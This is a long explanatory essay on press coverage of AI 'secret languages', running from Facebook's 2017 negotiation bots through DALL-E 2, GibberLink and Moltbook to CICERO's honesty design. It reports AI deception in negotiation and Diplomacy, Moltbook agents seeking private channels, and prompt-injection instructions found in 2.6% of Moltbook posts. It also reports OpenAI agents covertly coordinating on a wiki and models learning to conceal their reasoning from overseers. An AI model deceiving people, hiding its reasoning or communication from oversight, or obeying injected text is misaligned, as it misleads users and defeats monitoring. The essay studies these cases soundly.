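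The transcript must have helped, because it was short and strange, and almost every outlet printed some of it. The printed example of deception, by contrast, reads like ordinary haggling, and readers need the table of point values to see anything suspicious. HotHardware played up the transcript's strangeness by asking readers to imagine bots "plotting and scheming in the background". Still, the transcript had been public since 20 June at the latest, and for more than a month people had found it funny or interesting.

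Reports in June described the bots' private language but no emergency, and the reaction was mostly curiosity. In late July, reports added that researchers had shut the bots down, apparently in alarm, and the reaction turned to fear. The reported shutdown gave the story an event and suggested that the people who understood the bots best thought they were dangerous. The deception claim came with no such event or sign of danger, since the researchers had presented the deception as a success and had not stopped anything because of it.

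This comparison is suggestive, but the shutdown wording and the Musk quarrel arrived within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Fast Company published "Then they stopped it" on 14 July, but the panicked headlines came two weeks later, after Digital Journal had attributed the stop to fear and Musk and Zuckerberg had clashed. This suggests that reporting the stop was not enough by itself to produce those headlines.

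Some critics blamed the companies. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register for its article *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* that large corporate labs were promoting their results too aggressively, in articles that look like journalism but make little effort to be objective. Facebook's post partly supports him. Besides referring to the bots' "own language", Facebook claimed that they "think intelligently about what to say" and that the model keeps negotiating until it succeeds. Yet the version that Facebook called its best failed to reach a deal in more than four out of ten conversations with people. Company publicity explains the wording of the language claim but not the panic, because the journalists who worked directly from Facebook's post in June did not report one.

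The errors spread because reporters rewrote earlier stories without checking them. This explanation has the strongest evidence, since the copied phrases and the extra "can" are visible in the articles. Anyone who opened the paper would have found that the researchers had held the bot's partner fixed on purpose. But copying would have spread a dull story too, so it explains little about why this one was so popular.

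### The researchers answer

Batra came back from a conference to find his social media full of doomsday articles. On 31 July he wrote on Facebook that the coverage was "clickbaity and irresponsible". He argued that AI agents that invent their own languages are an established subject of research, with publications going back decades. He also argued that changing the settings of an experiment is different from shutting down an AI; otherwise, every researcher would be shutting one down "every time they kill a job on a machine". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) quotes much of the post, and Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that CNBC shared it.

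IANS, whose copy had spread the shutdown story through India, reported Batra's complaint on 2 August. Business Standard ran the report under the headline *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*. The headline still referred to a "malfunction", and the first sentence still described Facebook as "shutting down one of its AI systems". A reader who stopped there would have learned that a researcher disliked the coverage, but not that he disputed the facts.

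Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He then made Batra's argument about changing an experiment's settings in almost the same words, saying that researchers "stop" a job where Batra said they "kill" it. The two statements should therefore count as one team's agreed account rather than two independent ones. Lewis also admitted that the bots in some experiments were not using English as people do, "so we stopped those experiments".

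### Where the debunkers went too far

Lewis's admission means that "shut down" was partly true, since the team stopped some training runs because of the bots' language. The press reports were wrong about the scale, the motive and the date. Facebook did not end the project, nobody has produced evidence that the researchers were afraid, and the runs ended before the June announcement, not during a weekend in late July. When BOOM asked Wilson whether Facebook had shut the system down, he replied that "here's a point where literalism is difficult" and that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, which probably meant shutting them down for a moment.

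Several debunkers were less careful. The Register wrote that "no AI was shut down or killed" and that the researchers had found and fixed a "software bug". Lewis's statement contradicts the first claim, at least if stopping an experiment counts as shutting it down. "Bug" is also misleading, because the program did what its designers had specified, and the remedy was a different training procedure.

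McKay (2017) got the central point right in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, published by Gizmodo on 31 July. He wrote that Facebook "did indeed shut down the conversation", but because it wanted bots that could talk to people. He compared the coverage to a game of telephone, but he also repeated Fast Company's mistaken term "generative adversarial network". He accepted Facebook's performance claims uncritically and joked that professional negotiators were the people who ought to panic.

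McKay found the bots' shorthand understandable once someone explained it, and Snopes called it "easily decipherable". But Snopes also printed Lewis's statement that the bots' simple language "was hard for people to understand". Lewis is the better witness, and nobody has published a translation of the exchange that outsiders can check. The debunkers seem to have wanted the messages to be harmless, so they treated them as clear, though the messages could have been both harmless and hard to understand.

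The BBC's Chris Baraniuk was more cautious. In the passage The Drum quotes, he rejected the idea that the bots had invented a language to elude their masters, and he left open whether their approach worked. But he still wrote that the networks were "simply trying to modify human language" to interact more successfully. Judging by the training procedure, they were not trying to modify anything, and the drift in their language was a by-product of training them to score points.

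The Logical Indian overcorrected the most in rejecting the false story of a dangerously clever machine. It said the team had "intentionally programmed" the bots to experiment with language, when the drift was a side effect that the team took steps to prevent. It also falsely claimed that Facebook "did shut down the project" because the AI was "too dumb", which repeated the shutdown from the original story and changed only the reason.

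The Independent amended its article but still describes the robots as "shut down" in the headline. It now says in the first sentence that Facebook "abandoned an experiment", and explains in a note at the end that the programs were not doing the work required and that nobody feared the results.

The evidence about motive comes mainly from the researchers, who had an interest in playing the matter down. But their account fits what they did before anyone accused them of panicking. The paper had already explained in June why they held one bot fixed. Facebook also released the code with the announcement, so anyone could run the bots and change how they trained. It would have been unlikely to do so if it had just shut the system down for fear of losing control.

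## Later stories of secret machine languages, 2022 to 2026

Since the Facebook story, the press has reported secret languages in an image generator (2022), between two telephone assistants (2025) and on a social network for AI agents (2026). Unlike Facebook's bots, none of these systems had drifted away from English while learning to bargain or cooperate. The people who corrected the stories got most of the facts right, but few mentioned that the 2017 drift was a real effect of reinforcement learning, or that it has since appeared in far more capable models.

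### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions, known as prompts. It was bad at spelling, so asking for a picture with words in it often produced gibberish lettering. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that some of this gibberish also worked as a prompt.

They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then entered the nonsense text from the picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. A longer string beginning "Contarra" produced bugs or pests in about half the images. When they put "eating" between the bird string and the bug string, some images showed birds eating bugs.

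Daras and Dimakis suggested a mundane explanation based on CLIP, the model DALL-E 2 relies on to turn captions into lists of numbers. Captions with similar meanings get similar lists. CLIP produces a list for nonsense too, and the one for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may be close to the one for "bird". The researchers also acknowledged that their method did not always work and that reliable strings were hard to find.

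Daras left out these qualifications on Twitter, where he wrote that DALL-E 2 "has a secret language". On a web page with the same title as the paper, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, he added that two whales in another picture were discussing their food "in the DALLE-2 language". The Independent put "secret language" in its headline. As in 2017, the people who announced the finding were the first to exaggerate it.

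This time the objections appeared in the same article. Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange 'secret language,' research suggests*, quoted Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the London nonprofit 80,000 Hours. When Hilton added "3d render" to the bug string, he got sea creatures and similar things instead of bugs. He thought the whale example was luck and that the results looked like "random noise". But he accepted that the bird string gave birds every time, and said "there's for sure something to this". Daras replied with another string, "tiboer", from a picture of two men talking about soccer, which produced sports in about 4 in 10 images.

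The 4 out of 10 result is hard to judge because Daras and Dimakis reported no comparison with nonsense they had made up themselves. If many invented strings also gave consistent pictures, the gibberish would sometimes match its original caption by chance, especially when researchers pick the best cases. Daras and Dimakis also had to read the distorted lettering by eye. The whales' subtitle is "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", or something close to it, in the paper and "Wa ch zod rea" on the web page.

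Aaron Snoswell, writing in The Conversation, also suggested that "Apoploe" produced birds because DALL-E 2 breaks words into fragments before processing them, and the word resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a bird family. The model also cannot reject a meaningless prompt, so it always draws something. Snoswell did not think either explanation was complete, but he concluded that the model probably had no secret language, partly because its nonsense words did not reliably combine into coherent pictures.

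Even the bird string, the best case, was not a message, since DALL-E 2 had no partner to communicate with. Nobody had rewarded it for inventing words, either. Snoswell and the researchers worried instead that nonsense prompts might get past filters against harmful images, and that a model with such unpredictable responses is hard to trust.

### GibberLink's sound signals

In February 2025, the engineers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built a demonstration called GibberLink at a hackathon in London. In their video, an AI agent phones a hotel on Starkov's behalf to ask about holding his wedding there, and another AI agent answers. Once they have established that they are both machines, they switch from English to high-pitched noises.

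The Express Tribune's *AI Chatbots switch to 'secret language' in viral clip* called the chatbots' language a "secret machine-only language" and reported that the clip had over 13.7 million views on X. The headline of The Independent's *Video of two AI agents speaking in secret language raises fears* (2025) also included the words "out-of-control artificial intelligence".

The developers had designed the switch. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes the set-up and reproduces Starkov's answers to common questions. Each agent had instructions to call a function once it had identified the other party as an AI agent and that party had agreed to change mode. The function ended the voice call and started ggwave, an existing open-source program that sends data as sound, much as dial-up modems did in the 1980s. The conversation then resumed where it had stopped.

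When someone asked whether the agents had come up with the protocol themselves, Starkov answered "Nope!" He also denied that the conversation was scripted, which may help explain why it looked spontaneous. The agents chose their own words and judged when the conditions for switching were met, but people had chosen the conditions and the signals. The signals weren't secret, since anyone could decode them by playing the video with ggwave's public web page open.

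ElevenLabs, the voice software company that hosted the hackathon, contributed to the misunderstanding. In *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the company correctly called GibberLink a protocol but also wrote that it lets agents switch to a "hyper-efficient sound-based language". Pidkuiko made a better comparison when he told Euronews that GibberLink was like a QR code in sound, and that people cannot read QR codes by eye but are not scared of them.

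Imitations soon appeared. Nilsson-Julien checked one for Euronews in *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?* (2025). The clip shows three chatbots that discuss an employee's badge number and then make the noises. Pidkuiko said that in many such videos no signal passed between the phones, and that somebody had edited in the sounds.

Nilsson-Julien's fact-check was accurate about GibberLink but ended with the old Facebook story. Nilsson-Julien wrote that Facebook had "abandoned an experiment" in 2017 after two programs began conversing in a language only they understood. The Independent's amended article uses the same phrase, though Facebook had continued the project.

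### Moltbook and the request for privacy

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model take actions on its user's computer and online. Every few hours, OpenClaw prompts the agent to read the forum and decide whether to post.

Screenshots soon spread in which agents seemed to be trying to escape human attention. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) described several in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*. One agent proposed a language that only agents could understand, and another asked, "Why do we communicate in English at all?" The New York Post wrote that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall". Elon Musk, who had contributed to the alarm about AI in 2017, saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point after which machine intelligence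 far exceeds that of people.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most widely shared screenshots about private communication. He had no obvious motive to play the story down, since the institute is known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He linked two of the screenshots to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist. Brown wrote more cautiously that the post may never have existed, which leaves open the possibility that someone had deleted it.

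Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, shared a post in which the writer complained that agents were always performing for a public audience and called for private spaces. Business Today (2026) reported MIT Technology Review's finding that a human posing as a bot had written it.

Posts linked to a marketer may still have been written by an AI. In *Moltbook*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examined an agent called Eudaemon_0 that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app its own human user had built. Alexander saw this promotion of the user's product as "excessive AI loyalty" rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control.

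### Batra's comparison with 2017

Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the Facebook bots and now runs an AI agent company, told Kahn that he was "seeing that same movie play out over and over again". He said that in both cases people saw intention and agency in behaviour that had a mechanical explanation, and that this "tells us more about ourselves than the bots".

The causes are different, however. Facebook's bots drifted while they were still learning from their scores. The models on Moltbook had finished training, as Kahn points out, so a successful post did not change the model that wrote it. Kahn thinks agents ask for private channels because bots are likely to write that on a forum for bots. Their training text includes science fiction about scheming machines and many Reddit users asking to continue by direct message. It probably also includes the coverage of Batra's experiment.

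The posts support this explanation. The agents, or the people posing as them, proposed a secret language in fluent English, whereas Facebook's bots never discussed having a language of their own. Imitation can also spread from one agent to another without any training. When an agent replies to a post about robot consciousness, that post becomes part of the text the agent is continuing, which makes a similar reply likely.

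In his account of 2017, Kahn corrects the shutdown story but is too confident about what the bots' messages meant. He writes that "i i can i i i everything else" meant one bot would take three items and the other would get the rest. The message contains five i's, only three of them after "can", and his interpretation remains a guess.

### The security problems were real

Moltbook's dangers came mostly from weak security rather than from agents plotting. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that a key in the site's public code gave anyone full access to its database. The database held 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account. It also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services. The agents could therefore already message each other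 privately, though anyone who found the key could read their messages.

Wiz's researchers could also rewrite existing posts, and they tested this by changing one. They contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the site closed the last security gap about three hours later. Until then, someone could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read.

Some people tried something similar without breaking in, by hiding instructions in posts. Kahn cites an analysis that found such instructions in 2.6% of posts. This attack, called prompt injection, relies on an agent treating text it reads as a command from its user. An agent with access to someone's files might then send them to a stranger. Kahn also reasonably argues that an agent with such access could do damage even if it were only imitating a plot. Batra called OpenClaw "a security nightmare" and said he would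 not install it on any personal device.

The same weaknesses made it hard to know who wrote what. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. An alarming post was therefore poor evidence of what AI agents do when left alone. But the lack of checks also meant nobody could show that people had written all the posts.

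### Where the Moltbook correction went too far

Some critics went beyond Stewart's findings. Michelle Santiago Cortes, writing in ArtReview, claimed that the viral screenshots about languages, religions and private communications were "easily traced back" to people with AI businesses to promote. Stewart had traced two screenshots to such people, and neither was about religion. In *On Moltbook*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted an industry executive as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". People set up the agents and wrote their general instructions, but OpenClaw then activated them on a schedule without a person approving each post. Stewart was more careful, telling Fortune (2026) that the site probably had a mixture of posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on topics that people had suggested.

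*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to separate autonomous posts from human-influenced ones. It analysed 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks. Li reasoned that an agent left to its schedule would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make those intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour would score 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

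Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral themes, including consciousness, religion and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous account.

Li's evidence for a purely human origin was weakest for talk of secret languages, the theme closest to the 2017 story. Li could not tell from the timing of the first account to raise it whether a person was involved, so Li looked at what happened after a 44-hour shutdown, when the agents' owners had to reconnect them. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which suggests that they depended on people returning to prompt them. Posts about secret languages fell only from 0.75% to 0.48%. Li rated their origin "mixed" and thought that agents might have kept the topic going by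 themselves.

Timing also doesn't reliably show who wrote a post. A person can tell an agent to post immediately but leave the wording to the model, and an agent may skip a turn because it finds nothing to answer. Li found that an account's timing was not associated with its use of promotional language or its owner's characteristics. Li took this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of human influence, but it could also mean that timing does not measure human influence very well.

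The shutdown was meant to be a decisive test, but Li describes what followed in two conflicting ways. In one version, human-influenced accounts came back first and made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In the other, scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The study is good evidence that people were heavily involved in Moltbook, but weaker evidence about who started any particular theme.

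Later that year, a better-documented case showed that agents sometimes communicate where nobody expects it. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June. The agents were trading answers to a timed test, and volunteers could read their posts, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The case involved no secret language, so looking for gibberish, as readers had learned to do from the 2017 story, or for human marketers, as they had learned from Moltbook, would not have helped them recognize it.

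### The drift that most corrections left out

The long-standing research that Batra pointed to in 2017 is called emergent communication. Researchers typically give agents a shared task and a set of symbols with no meaning, then reward them for completing the task. The symbols acquire meanings because agents that use them consistently do better. Kahn cites 2017 work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI, whose agents developed a compositional language, in which symbols combine to express more than each does alone.

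Language drift, by contrast, starts with a model that already writes English. Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020. They made a copy of the model, trained the copy to do well at the task, then trained the original to imitate the copy's messages, and repeated this many times. They expected regular, easily learned patterns to survive repeated imitation better than odd habits.

The same issue came back with reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If training rewards only the answer, the working can take any form that leads to a correct one. The model reads its own working as it continues, so training is changing a text that the model both writes and reads, without a second bot.

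The Chinese company DeepSeek described a clear example in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had trained an early version, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and a simple layout, but not for readable reasoning. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. Nilsson-Julien describes this as switching spontaneously from English to Chinese.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the working that are in the intended language. Suppose the intended language is English and a correct answer earns 1 point. A model that reasons entirely in English and gets the answer right earns 2 points, while one that gets it right but uses Chinese for a fifth of its words earns 1.8. Training therefore favours English unless using that much Chinese raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

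DeepSeek reported that the reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but accepted this in return for reasoning that people could follow. Nilsson-Julien wrote that the model's ability to find answers "was hindered", without mentioning that the decline was small. The decline may have occurred because mixing languages had helped the model reason, or only because training towards two goals leaves less room to improve on either. But in Lee and colleagues' translation experiment, a reward for plausible English improved the results, so keeping a model readable does not always make it perform worse.

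The reward also misses changes in how words are used, because it checks only which language each word belongs to. The exchange between Bob and Alice consisted almost entirely of English words and would have scored close to the maximum, as would a sentence from the translation experiment with "punk" in place of "child". DeepSeek's remedy addresses the most noticeable kind of drift, but a model could still drift from ordinary English while using English words.

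This history weakens part of the reassurance about Moltbook. Kahn wrote that reinforcement learning plays a relatively minor role in training language models, but a year after R1 that was already doubtful for reasoning models. His stronger point still holds, because the agents were not learning from their posts on Moltbook. He was also one of the few debunkers to discuss drift, and he reported Batra's concern about future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning and might learn continuously. Kahn thought that if such agents had to cooperate, they could well develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to follow.

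The most recent evidence points to a different problem. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. People who oversee AI systems read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace this check.

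An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. If so, rewarding readable language during reinforcement learning can solve only part of the problem, because it affects what a model writes, not the steps it no longer needs to write down.

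## How CICERO was built to be honest, and how it was reported in 2022

Language drift was one of the problems Meta's researchers faced when they built CICERO to play Diplomacy in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Science, 2022) cited the 2017 negotiation paper as evidence that bots trained against each other can succeed at a task while producing "uninterpretable language". Mike Lewis was first author on the 2017 paper and one of four corresponding authors on the CICERO paper.

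The citation makes the earlier result sound firmer than it was, because the 2017 paper gave no scores for the bots that drifted. However, Bakhtin and colleagues also cited a 2021 study that Lewis co-wrote. They did not mention that the 2017 paper had described its bots as having learned to deceive.

In 2017 the researchers had kept their bot readable by alternating reinforcement learning with imitation of human conversations. The CICERO team left messages out of reinforcement learning. A language model learned to write by imitating people, and a separate planner learned to choose moves through self-play without any conversation. The language model was never trained on the score, so CICERO's English could not drift toward whatever raised it. The separation also let the team pursue honesty by making the messages match the moves the planner had chosen.

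### A game of private promises

Seven players each control a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then submit orders that all take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's.

When two sides have equal support, usually neither moves, so a player acting alone rarely gets far. A neighbour's promise of support is therefore valuable, but the neighbour doesn't have to keep it.

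### How the planner weighs a promise

CICERO first predicts each player's likely orders from the board and the conversation, using a model trained on human games. A promise to retreat therefore makes a retreat look more probable. Other players could easily exploit this model if CICERO relied on it alone. Meta AI's technical announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" People usually write this only after an agreement, so a program that merely imitated them might give up Paris without having agreed to anything.

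A planning algorithm called piKL corrects for this. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. It predicts the mix of moves that maximises

*U* = *u* − *λD*

where *u* is the player's expected score, *D* measures how far the mix departs from normal human play, and *λ* sets how much that departure counts. With a large *λ*, the predicted player follows human habit. With a small one, the predicted player breaks an agreement whenever doing so pays. CICERO does not label incoming messages as true or false. It gives a promise less weight if breaking it would benefit the sender.

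CICERO chooses its own move in a similar way. It picks the move with the highest value of *u* + 0.003 × log *τ*, where *u* is its expected score and *τ* is the probability that a person in its position, having had the same conversations, would make that move. The second term slightly favours moves that fit what CICERO has told people. Suppose a person would retreat half the time and attack one time in a hundred. The second term gives the retreat an advantage of 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012, on a scale where 1 is the maximum score for a game. CICERO will still attack if that raises its expected score by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

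The planner also did not account for one of the main drawbacks of breaking a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that it considered only how messages related to the current turn's moves, not how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Teaching the language model to match the plan

CICERO's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. The researchers trained it first on text from the internet and then on nearly 12.9 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy.net. They labelled each of these messages with an intent, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient, so that the model would learn to write messages that fit a given plan.

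The researchers trained a second model to predict the moves a message implied, and used its predictions as labels. They didn't use the moves the two players went on to make, because Diplomacy players lie. If someone wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked, labelling the message with the attack would teach CICERO to write friendly promises when it planned to attack. With the second model's prediction, the label would be "support into Belgium", so even a human lie could become an example of a message that matches the plan in its label.

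The second model also had to avoid learning from players' lies. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that the team had no list of lies to remove, so it looked for signs of them in the following turn. The researchers used a dialogue model to estimate how likely a player would then be to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They also added the line "I've entered those orders" from each player to the conversation to signal that the two had agreed.

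On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the predicted moves included the ones discussed 97% of the time. Removing suspected lies had raised that figure slightly, from 93%, but this step would probably miss lies that players rarely noticed or complained about.

During a game, the planner supplies the intent. CICERO's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make, so its statements about its own moves are meant to be true. Bakhtin and colleagues said this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty". The recipient's part is whichever of the recipient's plausible moves would help CICERO most, so CICERO's suggestions to others are meant to serve its own interests.

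The check on honesty was narrow in other ways. An intent covers only moves, so it cannot ensure that CICERO gives its real reason for a move or describes a third player's plans accurately. It also includes moves for later turns, but a model that imitates people produced these without any planning. A promise not to attack next year therefore reflected what a person might plan in CICERO's position.

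### What the filters removed

Even when given a clear intent, the language model sometimes wrote messages that did not match it. Two expert players on the research team rated messages for 126 game situations they had picked as interesting. They found 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% for a version that wrote without intents. CICERO therefore drafted several messages and filtered them. A group of 16 classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected about half of all drafts in the live games.

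Another filter checked each message against the intent by estimating whether sending it would make CICERO's planned move seem less likely. If the drop was large enough, the filter discarded the message. Expert players had annotated 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO and found 20 that contradicted the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but discarded about 24% of the others. That would have left roughly 760 messages, including seven mismatches, and reduced the share of mismatches from about 2% to just under 1%.

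Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also used these messages to set the filter's threshold, so the 65% may be too favourable. But the same figures indicate that outright contradictions were uncommon before filtering, at least in ordinary games.

The value filter was meant to stop CICERO from sending messages that would hurt its own plans. A program that always writes about its real plans may warn its target before an attack, which Brown and colleagues compared to announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. CICERO estimated how each of eight draft messages would change the recipient's moves, and how well its own planned move would then do. If the drafts' estimated results differed enough, it discarded the three worst and chose at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

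CICERO's message filtering resembled the dialogue rollouts of 2017, although it only rejected the worst messages instead of picking the best, so it influenced the wording less. But its estimate of a message's effect came closer to the 2017 paper's standard for deceit, which required a speaker to form a hypothesis about what the listener believes. Brown and colleagues wrote that, in their method, "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". By "beliefs" they meant the program's predictions of how the recipient would act, which is weaker than understanding another mind. Still, CICERO chose what to tell people partly by how it would affect what they expected.

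### How a true message becomes false

Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which CICERO, playing France, offers to stop fighting England so that England can concentrate on Russia. CICERO's plans then depend on the reply:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic. The planner gives England an 85% chance of leaving, and CICERO plans to withdraw the fleet and move its armies away from the coast.
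- England answers that it cannot trust CICERO. The planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, and CICERO plans to attack Edinburgh.
- England demands that CICERO also move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO plans to withdraw the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

Suppose England agrees and CICERO replies, "I'm heading back to the North Atlantic." The message is sincere in the designers' sense because it matches CICERO's current plan. A minute later, Germany privately offers to support a French attack on Edinburgh. The planner runs again and calculates that attacking would raise CICERO's expected score by 2 percentage points. That is more than the 1.2 points in the earlier calculation, so CICERO now plans to attack.

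When the turn ends, CICERO plays its most recent plan. England, which left the Channel because of a message that was true when CICERO sent it, finds a French fleet attacking Edinburgh. The published design includes no step for telling England that the plan has changed. CICERO might write to England again, but the value filter could reject any message that revealed the attack.

The example helps separate three kinds of conduct that the word "dishonest" can cover:

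| Conduct | What CICERO would do in the example | How the design treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Plan the attack and write that it is withdrawing | Training and the intent filter work against it |
| Withholding | Plan the attack and avoid mentioning it | The value filter sometimes favours it |
| Changing plans | Plan to withdraw, write so, then attack | The planner allows it until the turn ends |

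England would have trouble telling the first case from the third, since it sees the same message and the same attack in both. Both are broken commitments, but only the first clearly fits the intentional sense of deception. The third could still count in the behavioural sense if CICERO regularly left people with false beliefs that worked to its advantage. Researchers would have to examine many games to find out.

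CICERO also made mistakes. In a test game, it asked Italy to move a unit to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. The researcher playing Italy pointed out that the move had been CICERO's idea. CICERO gained nothing from the contradiction, which is a good reason to see it as an error rather than deception.

These distinctions were less clear in fast games. The paper states that CICERO recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, but Brown and colleagues describe shortcuts for when time was short. CICERO could reuse an intent for several outgoing messages if nobody had written back. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player, and another updated the orders. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, and only a new message from its intended recipient would interrupt it. CICERO could therefore still be sending England a promise based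 on a plan that Germany's offer had just overturned. The promise would then be false when it arrived, although no part of the program had deliberately generated a lie.

### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. If nobody had won outright after eight game years, the game ended and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. For example, if five players finished with 10, 8, 6, 6 and 4 centres, the leader would score 100/252, or about 40%, with only 29% of the centres.

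The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100%, so the average score is 14.3%. CICERO averaged 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

It is less certain how much CICERO's conversation contributed to these results. Brown and colleagues compared the moves CICERO planned before each conversation with those it made afterward, and found that talking helped players support each other more effectively. But pairs of human players coordinated better. In later experiments, limiting CICERO's messages made little difference to its score, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

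CICERO's opponents did not know which player was a program. WebDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research and that some types of game included AI players, but the researchers did not tell people that CICERO was in their game. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human. They also feared that people would treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it.

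During the 40 games, no player sent a message suggesting they thought they were playing a program, though one voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game. The researchers thought time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes. After the experiment, they informed all participants and asked for consent before publishing anyone's conversations.

The players mistook CICERO for a person, a false belief that had nothing to do with broken promises, and the researchers had designed the experiment to allow this. In 2017 the researchers had gone further and told their paid participants that the bots were human. How honest CICERO was in these games depends on whether this concealment counts, and the team's public statements about honesty were mostly about moves.

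### From "largely honest" to "never intentionally backstab"

In their main claim about honesty, near the end of the paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level play by controlling CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They added that CICERO occasionally contradicted its plans. The design supports "largely honest" as a description of their aim, but there is less evidence that CICERO was largely honest in the 40 games, because they did not report how often it stated a move and then failed to make it.

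Calling CICERO "helpful" is also generous. It often proposed moves that benefited both sides, but it chose them by how much they would help CICERO. Brown and colleagues were more direct in their ethics discussion, where they warned that similar methods could be used to manipulate people or defraud them of money.

Meta's announcements emphasized cooperation more than honesty. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), a short post for general readers, called the program the beginning of a new era for AI that can collaborate with people, but did not explicitly claim that it was honest. In its longer announcement, Meta AI wrote that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The paper and its supplement do not describe measuring whom players preferred, and the finding that human pairs coordinated better gives some reason to doubt the claim. On a page about CICERO's games, Meta AI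 promoted a video about its strength "through its use of honesty".

Lewis went further on Twitter, writing that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quoted both remarks and described CICERO as never "intentionally" lying, with quotation marks around that word.

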